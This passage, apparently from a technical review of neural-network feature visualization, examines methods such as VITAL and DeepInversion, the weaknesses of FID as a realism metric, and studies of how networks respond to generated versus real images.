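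This is unusually strong evidence that matching natural statistics does more than improve how the images look, since no one optimized them for the new network's accuracy on photographs. It shows that the images contain information useful for classification, but not that a person can tell from them what a unit responds to, because a network can learn a great deal from patterns that people can't see.

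Yin and colleagues noticed that objects in their generated images kept details such as a bear's head, while backgrounds were just plain green for grass or blue for ocean. They suggest that the classifier may retain only what it needs to make a decision, in which case we could learn something about the classifier from the missing detail. Another explanation they suggest is that every image starts from the same kind of noise.

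DeepInversion needs the means and variances stored in batch normalization layers, so it doesn't work on standard vision transformers, which lack those layers. It also makes images only for classes, not for hidden units.

### VITAL: the whole distribution

Görgün and colleagues designed VITAL to drop the assumption of a bell curve. For a class unit, it works as follows.

1. Choose 50 training photographs of the class at random.
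2. Run them through the network and record every channel at the end of five blocks of layers.
3. For each channel, sort the values in each photograph's map and average the values of the same rank across photographs. This gives one typical sorted list per channel.
4. Start from a random image and sort its values in the same way.
5. Change the image to reduce the squared differences between its sorted lists and the typical ones, and repeat.

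If g₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value in a channel for the generated image and n̄₍ᵢ₎ the average for the photographs, the loss is

L = Σ_layers mean of (g₍ᵢ₎ − n̄₍ᵢ₎)² + α₁TV(x) + α₂‖x‖

where the mean is over all channels and ranks in a layer, and each layer can have its own weight.

Suppose an ear channel has three positions, with the values 0, 3, 3 for one photograph and 1, 1, 4 for another. The typical sorted list is 0.5, 2, 3.5. A generated image with the values 4, 0, 2 has a loss of only 0.17 on this channel, because sorting discards the ears' positions. An image covered in ears, with the value 3.5 everywhere, has a loss of 3.75. VITAL therefore discourages the repeated patterns common in ordinary visualizations.

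When Görgün and colleagues matched only the early blocks of a ResNet-50, they got mainly colours and textures. Matching later blocks added shape and structure, along with more fine noise. Matching all five blocks gave the best pictures.

VITAL's loss has no term that raises the activation of the class unit, yet a ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 percent of the resulting images to the right class. This happens because a ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last block and computes every class score as a weighted sum of those averages. If an image matches the typical sorted list in every channel, it also matches the photographs' average in every channel, so all its class scores equal the average scores of the reference photographs. Photographs of a class usually score highest for that class, so the image will too.

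### Reading VITAL's table

Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with other methods on five networks, using three visualizations per class for each. Besides FID, they reported how often CLIP classified the visualizations correctly. CLIP is a model trained to match pictures with captions, and it wasn't used to make any of the visualizations. They represented each class by averaging CLIP's vectors for 80 phrasings, such as "a photo of a {label}", and counted a visualization as correct if its CLIP vector was closest to that of its own class. The photographs in the table are those that the network under study classified correctly.

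| Network | Images | FID, own activations | FID, ResNet-50 activations | CLIP correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | – | – | 69.11 |
| | MACO | 360.74 | 360.74 | 12.87 |
| | DeepInversion | 35.76 | 35.76 | 29.90 |
| | VITAL | 58.79 | 58.79 | 66.62 |
| DenseNet121 | Photographs | – | – | 70.64 |
| | MACO | 1.80 | 418.60 | 9.33 |
| | DeepInversion | 0.20 | 93.26 | 10.00 |
| | VITAL | 0.27 | 79.40 | 58.70 |

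The paper says in one passage that it computes FID from the network being visualized, and in another that it uses ResNet-50 features for every architecture. The supplement includes both versions, and its figures show that the main table uses each network's own activations. Scores from different networks therefore can't be compared directly, because multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies the Fréchet distance by 100. DeepInversion's score of 0.20 on DenseNet121 does not mean that it worked better there than on ResNet-50, where it scored 35.76.

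It also changes the ranking. DeepInversion beats VITAL on DenseNet121's own activations but loses to it on ResNet-50 activations. Both of DeepInversion's wins in the table come from the network whose stored statistics it had matched. VITAL is far ahead on both networks when the images are scored with CLIP.

In the table, DeepInversion's images for DenseNet121 scored best of all on the measure that should reflect natural activations, yet CLIP recognized only one in ten. Images can therefore match the means, variances and even covariances of natural activations in the last hidden layer and still be unrecognizable to another model. Görgün and colleagues also found it hard to recognize a dog in DeepInversion's images of dogs, even when the images' activations in the last hidden layer fell among those of photographs of the right breed.

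CLIP's score also has limits as a measure of realism. For one transformer, ViT-L-16, VITAL's images scored 68.17 percent and the photographs only 64.78, though the visualizations were surely not more realistic. They were probably easier to name because they show the class in a more typical form, without the clutter and odd angles of real pictures.

MACO may have done worse here than it should have. The ResNet-50 under study assigned only 29 percent of MACO's images to the intended class, whereas Fel and colleagues reported that six other classifiers recognized between 82 and 97 percent of the images made for a ResNetV2. The two tests used different networks and image sizes. MACO also optimizes crops, so the network may respond less strongly to the whole picture. The size of VITAL's lead over MACO is therefore uncertain.

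### Testing a method on the statistic it optimizes

If a method minimizes a distance between activations, a small distance shows that the optimization worked, but it isn't evidence that the distance measures something worthwhile.

VITAL's FID on a ResNet-50 measures nearly the same statistics that VITAL optimizes. The FID uses the channel averages of the last block, and VITAL matches the distributions that determine those averages, so the first term of the Fréchet distance, the difference between the means, should be close to zero by construction. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that the FID is aligned with their objective, but they point to the size of the gap to other methods. We would expect a large gap if the other methods did not optimize the same thing. DeepInversion gets a similar advantage from the stored means and variances. MACO doesn't, because it constrains only the picture,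 so the comparison between the three is uneven.

VITAL's remaining FID comes mostly from a lack of variety. VITAL optimizes all its images of a class to match the same typical lists, while real photographs of that class differ from one another. This may explain why, in the supplement, using fewer reference photographs improved the FID even though CLIP recognized fewer images.

| Reference photographs | FID | CLIP correct (%) |
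|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.30 | 57.60 |
| 10 | 48.94 | 62.37 |
| 20 | 54.45 | 62.90 |
| 50 | 58.79 | 66.62 |
| 100 | 59.28 | 65.67 |

An average over 5 photographs keeps more of each photograph's peculiarities than an average over 50. If different visualizations use different photographs, the results will vary more, which lowers the FID, but each will be a less typical example. A researcher who tuned VITAL by FID alone would choose 5 photographs and get the images that CLIP recognized least.

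The same problem has appeared on a larger scale in research on image generators. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) uses the Fréchet distance as a training objective. *AdvFD* (2026) describes how a generator trained this way on certain fixed networks can improve its score on those networks much faster than on networks left out of training, an effect it calls "Fréchet hacking". DeepInversion's pattern on DenseNet121 looks similar, although DeepInversion matched batch-normalization statistics rather than minimizing the Fréchet distance itself.

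Evaluating a method on something it did not optimize avoids this problem. For VITAL, that could be a different network, the covariances between channels, or the layer-by-layer check by Geirhos and colleagues. That check compares activations position by position, and VITAL ignores position, so VITAL's images would not pass automatically. CLIP is a reasonable outside network, and VITAL's 66.62 percent is far better evidence than its FID.

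### What was already wrong with FID

FID had known faults even when no one optimized for it. It usually relies on an Inception-V3 network trained to distinguish the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) showed how much this affects the score. ImageNet has classes for seat belts and bow ties but none for faces, and the regions of generated portraits that influenced FID most were often outside the face.

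They then lowered the FID by selecting among generated images without altering them. They generated 250,000 images, weighted them to minimize the FID, and drew 50,000 according to those weights. The FID fell by 66 percent for portraits and 72 percent for images of places, but the selected images looked no better. The same distance computed with CLIP's activations fell by only 4 and 11 percent. They recommend confirming any improvement in FID with a network that was not trained on ImageNet.

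This fault matters less if the question is how one ImageNet classifier processes an image, because the classifier's insensitivity to some features is then part of what a researcher wants to study. It becomes a problem when researchers use the same number to measure realism, as Görgün and colleagues do with the FID.

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared 17 measures with human judgements. They found that FID did not reflect how realistic people considered images from diffusion models, and recommended using activations from DINOv2 instead. According to *TRIG* (2026), Jayasumana and colleagues replaced both FID's activations and its distance measure in 2024. Their metric, CMMD, uses CLIP's activations and the maximum mean discrepancy, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

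The number of images is also a problem. *TRIG* cites work by Chong and Forsyth showing that the bias from small samples depends on the generator being scored, so using equal numbers of images does not guarantee a fair ranking. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances* (2024), FID clearly separated synthetic from real ImageNet pictures only with more than 2,000 samples. Researchers often use tens of thousands of images to score generators with the Fréchet distance, according to *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026). MACO's evaluation used 500 visualizations per network. VITAL's evaluation would have had 3,000 at three per class, but the paper doesn't state how many were used to compute the FID.

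FID is still the dominant benchmark for image generation, according to *CADMA* (2026), though recent work uses it with more care. The best generators now get better FID scores than real validation photographs, which can't be a sensible ranking of realism. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* rescaled the distance for each of six networks and averaged the results, and by this measure the same generators were far from the photographs. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) argues that apparent contradictions in earlier results come from treating the distance as a measure of the quality of individual images.

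That argument applies especially to feature visualizations. *CADMA* points out that FID and CMMD each combine image quality and variety into a single score. A generator should produce images that are both good and varied. A visualization is often supposed to show what is typical, so a lack of variety may be harmless, but it still worsens the score.

### What people made of VITAL's images

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge the images in an online survey with three parts.

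1. Participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image matched it, for ten classes.
2. They saw photographs that strongly activate a hidden unit and rated how well the images by VITAL and MACO reflected them, for ten sets of photographs.
3. They saw nine images without any label and described each in a word or a short phrase. A language model then scored how close the description was to the correct class name.

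VITAL did best in all three parts. In the third, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'. The worst 5 percent of its descriptions began at a similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the others.

The second part is partly circular because VITAL optimizes an image to share the statistics of photographs that strongly activate the unit, and participants then judged whether the image resembled such photographs. The third part is more convincing because participants could identify the class with neither a name nor photographs to guide them. None of the three parts asked participants to predict how the network would respond to a new photograph.

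A second study with 42 participants followed Fel and colleagues' choice task. For nine hidden units, participants were right 95.2 percent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 percent with MACO and 87.3 percent with the standard recipe. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method, so VITAL's lead over MACO would be eight answers. A simple test that treats the answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06 for that difference. For four class units, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100 percent.

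Neither study included photographs as a competing type of explanation. Photographs were the obvious comparison, because in earlier experiments they did at least as well as synthetic images, and VITAL has to collect suitable photographs before it can make its images. The extra step of generating images is justified only if they show people something that the 50 photographs don't.

### The unit or the photographs?

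Suppose someone changed only the last layer of a ResNet-50, so that its "cat" unit responded to pizzas. Activation maximization, MACO and DeepInversion would all produce a different image for that unit, because their losses all include the unit's output. VITAL's basic method for class units would still produce a cat. It would select the same photographs by label and match their activations in the same blocks, and neither step depends on the last layer.

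For class units, VITAL shows how the hidden layers represent photographs with a given label. The picture is informative about those layers because features they discard can appear in it only by chance. But it doesn't show whether the class unit uses a given feature. If most cat photographs include a sofa and some channel detects sofas, VITAL should draw something like a sofa even if that channel has no effect on the cat unit.

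When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs from other classes to each class's reference set, the share of generated images that CLIP recognized fell from 66.62 to 47.30 percent. The network and its units were unchanged, so the drop came from the reference photographs. The ResNet-50 still assigned 99.93 percent of the images to the intended class, another sign that its classifications are a poor guide to what the images show.

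VITAL addresses this problem by multiplying each activation by its relevance to the target unit before sorting, so that the loss compares A · R instead of A. It computes the relevance R with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the target unit's activation and divides it among the units of the previous layer according to how much each contributed. The method then repeats this division layer by layer towards the image.

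The invented cat unit has weights of 3, 3 and 1 for ears, whiskers and stripes. We can add a sofa unit with a weight of 0. Suppose the ear, whisker, stripe and sofa units have activations of 2, 2, 1 and 5 in a photograph. Without weighting, the sofa activation is the largest one that VITAL matches. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions to the cat score of 6, 6, 1 and 0, so weighting removes the sofa from what VITAL matches.

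The weighting could also help with the misleading example of a cow on grass. Unweighted matching would reproduce both the cow and the grass, but weighted matching should keep mainly the grass, which is what the unit responds to.

Görgün and colleagues apply the weighting to hidden units by default but not to class units. When they tried it for the mushroom class "agaric", the weighted picture showed only the cap and the colour of the spore print, while the unweighted one showed a whole mushroom. They describe this as a trade-off in which the weighted picture is more faithful to the network's reasoning and the unweighted one is easier for people to understand. VITAL's high CLIP scores for class units come from the unweighted version, so they measure how understandable the pictures are, which matters less for explaining the unit than faithfulness does.

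Hidden units are also a better case for VITAL because their reference patches are the ones that activate them most, so a change to the unit would also change the references. VITAL can group the patches first and make one image per group. For one ResNet-50 channel that responds to burritos and to dogs' bodies, this gave two separate images.

These images produced activations close in strength to those of natural images. For 90 hidden units of a ResNet-50, Görgün and colleagues used the two scores from *CoSy* to compare visualizations with the 50 photographs that activate each unit most.

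| Method | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| MACO | 0.26 | −0.97 |
| VITAL | 0.56 | 0.16 |

They treat higher values as better, but against such photographs an AUC of 0.5 and a MAD of 0 would mean that the generated images activate the units as strongly as the photographs do. VITAL comes close to both values. Images from the other two methods activated the units less than the best photographs did, even though the methods are designed to raise the activation. Borowski and colleagues had found the opposite in Inception-V1, where synthetic images produced activations about ten times as strong as photographs did. Perhaps the ResNet-50 is harder to optimize, or the settings were poorly suited to it.

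Relevance weighting depends on the accuracy of the relevance scores, which are estimates. *VITAL*'s supplement also shows results with scores computed by guided backpropagation, but agreement between the two methods wouldn't prove that either is right. A more direct test would be to use the same reference photographs to visualize several units that all respond to them, such as one for beaks and one for feathers. If the visualizations differed as expected, the differences could only have come from the units. One could then cover the beak or the feathers in new photographs and check that the corresponding unit's activation falls.

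VITAL seems to be the latest visualization method that matches hidden-layer statistics, although newer work could easily be published as model inversion, as DeepInversion was. Görgün and colleagues note that VITAL's images sometimes look like Manet paintings, and they suggest using diffusion models to make them photorealistic. They add that a diffusion model could introduce its own artifacts and make the images less faithful to the network under study.

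## Photorealistic images from generators: two studies that disagree

A generator that makes a visualization look realistic may also add features of its own. Görgün and colleagues see this risk in diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a written description. One way to avoid this is to use pictures from a text-to-image model that works independently of the network under study. Two studies disagree on whether networks respond to such pictures as they do to photographs. Kopf and colleagues found that the pictures activate class units about as strongly as photographs do, but Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026), in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, found that they mostly activate hidden units less than photographs do.

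### What a generator adds

Nguyen and colleagues, who ran activation maximization through a generator in 2016, tested how much of a picture came from the generator. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary ImageNet pictures and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They shuffled the quarters of the altered pictures for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the pictures for the third. They then used the same generator to visualize units for both the ordinary and the altered classes.

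The generator did not force coherent shapes, natural colours and sharp detail on the visualizations, because the units for altered classes produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail. However, the experiment covers only these three coarse properties, and it can't show whether a particular beak or wheel came from the unit or from the generator.

Odd compositions also came from the network. Visualizations of the "school bus" unit often showed only part of a bus at the edge of the picture. Only 2 percent of the class's training photographs showed a bus in a standard view. When the researchers moved these standard-view photographs into their own class and trained a new network, visualizations of the new class's unit showed whole buses with wheels and windows.

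In other cases, the generator limited what people could see. It drew the faces of people and animals poorly, so a visualization without a clear face is weak evidence that a unit doesn't respond to faces. The pictures also got worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for a ResNet. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the generator suited only networks similar to CaffeNet, or that the gradient became less useful in deeper networks.

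Their method also included an early attempt to keep hidden activations natural. The generator's code is a list of activations for one of CaffeNet's late layers, and the researchers restricted each entry to a range computed from the activations of validation photographs. This substantially improved the pictures. Like DeepInversion's penalty, the restriction treats each unit separately, so unnatural combinations of activations are still possible.

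Researchers still steer generators towards images that activate a chosen target. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to make images that should strongly activate parts of the brain. It steers the generator through CLIP's activations but predicts the brain's responses with a model built on a different network, DINO. This guards against images that depend on CLIP's quirks, but both networks could still respond to the same artifact of the generator.

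### Close-ups of single objects

CoSy uses generated images to test written descriptions of units, so it works only if units respond to those images much as they do to photographs. Correct descriptions would fail if generated images activated every unit weakly, and wrong ones would pass if the images activated every unit strongly.

Other tests, surveyed in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), avoid this problem by using labelled photographs or human raters. But a description can mention anything, and often there are no labelled photographs of what it mentions. CoSy is still used as a benchmark, for example in *LINE* (2026).

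Kopf and colleagues checked the assumption on class units, since the correct description of a class unit is known. They picked 50 ImageNet classes at random and generated 50 images of each with Stable Diffusion XL, using the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of" followed by the class name. They fed these images and photographs of the same classes into a ResNet18, a DenseNet161, GoogLeNet and a vision transformer, and recorded the activation of the matching class unit.

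In all four networks, the median activation was slightly higher for generated images than for photographs. For the "coffee mug" unit of the ResNet18, the two sets of activations overlapped strongly. Kopf and colleagues call the difference small because zero lay within one standard deviation of the average difference. This criterion is lenient because, with 50 classes, the standard error of the average is only about a seventh of the standard deviation between classes. An average difference of half a standard deviation would be small by their criterion but very unlikely to arise by chance.

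A systematic difference of that kind would hardly matter for scoring class units. With the correct class name, the average AUC was at least 0.98 in every network (chance is 0.5), and the generated images activated the class unit 6 to 13 standard deviations more strongly than the average photograph. With randomly chosen class names, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.49, so the strong activation depends on what the images show.

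An error would matter more in hidden layers. For hidden units of the vision transformer, even the best method for writing descriptions produced an average difference of only 1.67 standard deviations, so a bias of half a standard deviation would be almost a third of the difference. Kopf and colleagues could not repeat their check on hidden units because nobody knows the correct descriptions. Some descriptions, such as "white areas", are also hard for a generator to draw, so a correct description may get a low score. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that a good description should be easy to understand anyway.

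The slightly higher activations may come from how typical the generated images are. The average CLIP similarity was 0.89 between two generated images of the same class and 0.72 between a generated image and a photograph. The paper gives no figure for pairs of photographs, so we can't tell exactly how much less varied the generated images are. But a mug that fills the picture is probably easier to classify than one on a crowded desk.

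### Whole scenes and a hidden layer

Sen Sarma and colleagues used photographs of whole scenes from SUN2012, a collection in which people have labelled the objects in each picture. They trained an Inception-V3 network to recognize the scenes and studied its last hidden layer, which has 64 units. They generated two images for each of 793 test photographs.

- From text alone, Stable Diffusion XL drew a realistic photo of the same type of scene, with a list of the objects labelled in the photograph.
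- From the photograph and text, the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 altered the photograph moderately, which preserved most of its layout.

They also gave labels such as "bathtub" or "skyscraper" to 25 of the 64 units. A program suggested labels by looking for objects that distinguished the pictures that activated a unit from those that did not, and the researchers checked the suggestions on images from the web. The labels are only approximate, since one "toilet" unit was active for every web picture of a toilet but also for 61 percent of the other pictures, though usually much more weakly.

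The researchers called a unit activated if it reached at least 80 percent of its highest activation on any of the photographs. "Highly active" is a better name for this, since the average photograph had only 0.8 such units out of 64. They tested four hypotheses:

1. A photograph has more highly active units than its generated version.
2. Labelled units that are relevant to the photograph have lower activations for the generated version. A unit counts as relevant if its label matches an object in the photograph or, in a separate test, if it is highly active for the photograph.
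3. Of the units that are highly active for the photograph, fewer are highly active for the generated version.
4. A photograph has more highly active labelled units than its generated version.

They repeated the tests with degraded copies of the photographs instead of generated images, to find out whether poor image quality could explain the results. They used JPEG compression at a medium setting, a mild blur and a medium blur. The table gives the effect sizes from the Wilcoxon tests, where a positive number means the photographs had higher values. The last row shows how many units had a lower average activation than they did for the photographs.

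| Test | Text alone | Photograph and text | JPEG | Mild blur | Medium blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of highly active units | 0.20 | 0.36 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 2. Activation, label matches an object | 0.42 | 0.66 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 2. Activation, highly active for the photograph | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 3. Units that stay highly active | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
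| 4. Number of highly active labelled units | 0.29 | 0.42 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Units with a lower average, of 64 | 42 | 53 | 12 | 22 | 37 |

All the tests with generated images were statistically significant. The researchers then repeated them on a different network, ResNet50V2, with 1,370 photographs from ADE20K, another collection of labelled scenes. They also used a newer generator, FLUX.1.

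| Test | Stable Diffusion, text alone | Stable Diffusion, photograph and text | FLUX.1, text alone | FLUX.1, photograph and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Number of highly active units | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 2. Activation, label matches an object | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| 2. Activation, highly active for the photograph | 0.99 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 3. Units that stay highly active | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
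| 4. Number of highly active labelled units | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Units with a lower average, of 64 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 31 |

Sen Sarma and colleagues conclude that real and generated images can activate hidden layers differently, and that image degradation contributes to the difference but is unlikely to be the only cause. They describe the work as an initial step.

### Choosing units that the photograph activates

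The largest effects in both tables come from tests whose results were probably guaranteed by how the units were chosen. The paper does not discuss this problem.

If someone photographs four bathrooms twice each and records one unit's activation, the pairs of activations might be (9, 3), (3, 9), (4, 4) and (2, 2). The first and second photographs both average 4.5, so neither set activates the unit more. But if we keep only the pairs in which the first photograph reached at least 8, only (9, 3) remains, and the first photograph appears to activate the unit far more. Selecting by the second photograph instead would give the opposite result.

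Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A very high activation is due partly to the kind of scene and partly to details of the particular photograph, such as the light on a towel. Another image of the same kind of scene will usually lack those details, whether it is photographed or generated.

The second version of hypothesis 2 selects units in this way. It produced effect sizes of 0.97 and 0.99 for generated images in the first experiment, but also 0.50 for JPEG copies and 0.60 for mildly blurred ones. When the researchers chose units by their labels instead, JPEG copies and mild blur had almost no effect.

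Hypothesis 3 has the same problem and another one. The test uses only the units that are highly active for the photograph and counts how many are also highly active for the other image. If the photograph has two such units, the other image can only score 0, 1 or 2, so every difference is positive or zero. Because the Wilcoxon test drops the zeros, the effect size has to be 1.00, as it is in all nine comparisons. The tiny p-values mainly reflect how many pairs differed at all.

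*NeuroVolve* (2025) generates images to match desired brain responses. It compares predicted responses to the 100 best photographs and the 100 best generated images, but uses the same model to choose the images and to score them. It cautions that the comparison is therefore not an independent validation.

The averages behind hypothesis 3 are more useful than the test itself. Photographs had an average of 0.80 highly active units each. Of these, 0.48 (60 percent) remained highly active for the JPEG copy, 0.16 (20 percent) for the image made from the photograph and text, and 0.06 (7 percent) for the image made from text alone. The average unit is highly active for about 1.3 percent of photographs, so an unrelated photograph would preserve roughly that share, or more if a few units are highly active much more often than the rest. Generated images thus fall between a compressed copy and an unrelated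 photograph, as a second photograph of the same kind of scene probably would.

### Counting the units that fell

The counts of 42 and 53 units are also less informative than they seem, because the paper counts a unit as suppressed if its average activation fell at all. For one of the 53, it fell by 0.003, while the largest drop was 0.60. If generated images made no difference, about 32 of the 64 units would still have a lower average by chance. The two FLUX.1 experiments gave counts of 34 and 31, which the paper describes as significant suppression, but both are close to the number expected by chance.

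Even a count far from 32 may mean little, because units don't vary independently. A small change in contrast, for instance, could shift most of them in the same direction. Medium JPEG compression hardly changes what a picture shows, yet only 12 units had a lower average for JPEG copies, and presumably most of the other 52 had a higher one. That is about as far from an even split as 53 is.

A simple way to estimate how often counts such as 42 or 53 arise by chance is to swap the photograph and the generated image at random within each pair, recount the units, and repeat this thousands of times. Swapping preserves the connections between units, so the estimate would account for them.

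### What survives

The tests of hypotheses 1 and 4, and of hypothesis 2 with matching labels, don't select units by their response to the photograph. In all of these tests, generated images had lower values than photographs, and neither JPEG compression nor mild blur reproduced the difference. These results are reasonable evidence that the generated images activated the layer differently.

Medium blur, however, reproduced it in all of the tests. Sen Sarma and colleagues point out that the p-values for medium blur were larger, and they take this to suggest that generated images have a stronger effect. But a p-value also depends on how many pairs differ. For hypothesis 1, the photograph had more highly active units than the image made from text in 60.0 percent of untied pairs, and more than the image with medium blur in 60.6 percent. The average difference was larger for the generated images,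 at 0.54 units compared with 0.33 for medium blur. The published effect sizes for hypotheses 1 and 4 don't reflect how large the differences were, because they match the gap between the shares of untied pairs with positive and negative differences.

The clearest evidence comes from units whose label matched an object in the photograph. Their average activation fell by 0.74 for images made from text and by 1.20 for images made from the photograph and text, but by only 0.19 for medium blur. These comparisons often use several units from the same photograph, so they aren't independent and the p-values are too small, but this doesn't affect the size of the drop.

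Altering a photograph had a much weaker effect in the second experiment. With ResNet50V2, the effect sizes for images made from the photograph and text were 0.19 and 0.21, about the same as for medium blur in the first experiment. The researchers noticed that Stable Diffusion 1.5 visibly distorted low-resolution photographs, which may explain why its effect was so large with SUN2012. Images made from text alone still had large effects, at 0.57 and 0.52.

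But images made from text alone may also differ from the photograph in what they show. A generator given a long list of objects can leave some out, and if the picture has no bidet, the "bidet" unit should be less active. The paper reports no check that the objects were present. The prompt also called every scene an "interior", while labels such as "snowy mountain" suggest that many photographs were taken outdoors. The drop may therefore reflect missing or unsuitable content rather than a different response to the same content. Sen Sarma and colleagues mention style, lighting, composition and scene complexity as differences that future work should examine.

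### The control that is missing

A JPEG copy shows exactly the same towels in the same light as the original photograph. It therefore can't show how much activations normally vary between two pictures of bathrooms. To measure this, the researchers would need a second photograph of the same kind of scene:

1. For each photograph, find another with the same scene label and as many of the same labelled objects as possible.
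2. Repeat all the tests with the second photograph in place of the generated image, choosing units by the same rules.
3. Compare the two sets of results.

This would serve the same purpose as the same-class baseline in Geirhos and colleagues' check. Suppose a second photograph of the same kind of scene preserved 10 percent of the highly active units and an unrelated one preserved 1 percent. On a scale from 0 for the unrelated photograph to 1 for the second photograph, images made from text alone, at 7 percent, would score (7 − 1) / (10 − 1) = 0.67. If the second photograph preserved only 7 percent, the text-only images would score 1, and the apparent suppression would be ordinary variation between pictures.

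A photograph of the same room from a slightly different position might be a fairer control for images that keep the layout of the original. Collections of single photographs rarely include one, but frames from a video would work.

Another control uses the same images but selects the units that are highly active for the generated image, then measures how much their activity drops for the photograph. If the drop is about as large as in the original test, selection explains most of the original result. If it is much smaller, generated images lack something that activates the units chosen in the original test.

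### How both results can be true

The two studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Kopf and colleagues | Sen Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | class units at the output | last hidden layer, 64 units |
| Pictures | single objects | whole scenes |
| Prompt | close-up of one object | type of scene and a list of objects |
| Pairing | none, 50 generated images per class | each photograph with its generated version |
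| Baseline | photographs of the same class | the original photograph, with degraded copies as controls |
| Activation for generated images | slightly higher | mostly lower |

The prompt may matter most. An image of a kitchen with a dozen listed objects can go wrong in more ways than a close-up of a single mug. In the measurements by Kopf and colleagues, generated images were also less similar to photographs for scenes than for objects. The highest average similarity on CLIP was 0.64 for scenes and 0.72 for objects, but these figures may not be comparable without a baseline for photographs.

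Both results could hold even for a single generated picture, because the studies measured different layers. Suppose a cat unit's activation is three times an ear unit's activation, plus three times a whisker unit's, minus twice a wheel unit's. A photograph of a cat beside a bicycle activates all three hidden units at 2, so the cat unit's activation is 8. A generated close-up of a cat activates the ear and whisker units at 1.5 and the wheel unit at 0, so the cat unit's activation is 9. The generated picture activates every hidden unit less than the photograph does, but it activates the cat unit more.

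Neither study recorded both layers for the same images, so we don't know whether this happens in practice.

### Other layers and other pictures

More recent comparisons also reach different conclusions about where in a network real and generated images differ. *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap* (2025) compares photographs of driving scenes with computer-rendered versions in a ResNet trained on ImageNet. Images from the same collection were close together in the early layers, while images of the same scene, whether real or rendered, were close together in later layers.

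Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Consistency Matters*, found a different pattern in CLIP when they examined how activations change from one layer to the next. Real and generated images overlapped in the early layers and near the end, but separated in the middle. The researchers hypothesize that generators get textures and overall meaning right but are less consistent in how parts fit together. The separation is visible in t-SNE plots, which reduce many dimensions to two and can distort the distances between groups.

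Their detector for generated images provides firmer evidence. Using the middle layers, it averaged 96.9 percent accuracy on images from a range of generators, compared with 85.8 percent for an older detector that uses only CLIP's final output. The detectors also differ in other ways, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole gain. If the middle layers do show the largest differences, Kopf and colleagues and Sen Sarma and colleagues both looked too late in the network to find them.

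However, differences can also persist to a network's final output. Asperti (2026), in *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, compared CLIP's final outputs for paintings by people and generated ones. He calculated the directions in which the outputs varied most, without using labels for which paintings were generated. The two groups largely separated along those directions, and the separation remained after he removed the colours, cropped the pictures or greatly reduced their resolution. Simple image statistics explained little of the separation.

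Asperti then altered generated paintings to move them along the main direction. He changed each pixel by at most about 5 percent of the full brightness range, which people could barely see. One painting still moved from 0.03 to 0.43 on an axis where the other examples started between −0.45 and −0.11.

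## Metamers: matching activations without a recognizable image

Asperti's barely visible changes to a painting greatly altered its CLIP output. Conversely, an image that looks like static can produce almost the same late-layer activations as a photograph of a dog. Researchers call such an image a metamer of the photograph. According to MIT News, the term comes from research on human perception, where it described colours that look identical but consist of different wavelengths of light.

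### Inverting a layer

A researcher makes a metamer as follows.

1. Choose a photograph and a layer, and record the layer's activation vector A.
2. Start from an image of random noise and record its activation vector A′ at the same layer.
3. Compute the loss, which measures how far A′ is from A.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 3 with the new A′.

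The loss is

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image that activates nothing. Activation maximization pushes one unit up and leaves the others free, but here every unit in the layer has a target value.

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, used nearly the same procedure to measure how much of a photograph each layer preserves. They squared the loss and added two penalties, one on extreme pixel values and one on differences between neighbouring pixels (the smoothness penalty). They inverted each layer of a copy of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, for 100 photographs. The table shows the remaining error as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of two photographs. The strong smoothness penalty is 100 times the weak one.

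| Layer | Weak penalty (%) | Strong penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 10.0 | 40.8 |
| Fifth convolutional layer | 12.6 | 25.7 |
| Class scores | 5.3 | 8.5 |

Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered almost the original photograph from the first few layers and a blurrier version of it from the later convolutional layers. The images from the last layers had similar parts in a different arrangement, such as several flamingos at different positions and sizes. These pictures needed the strong penalty. With a much weaker one, the activations still matched very accurately, but the images barely resembled anything natural.

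### Why many images share one activation vector

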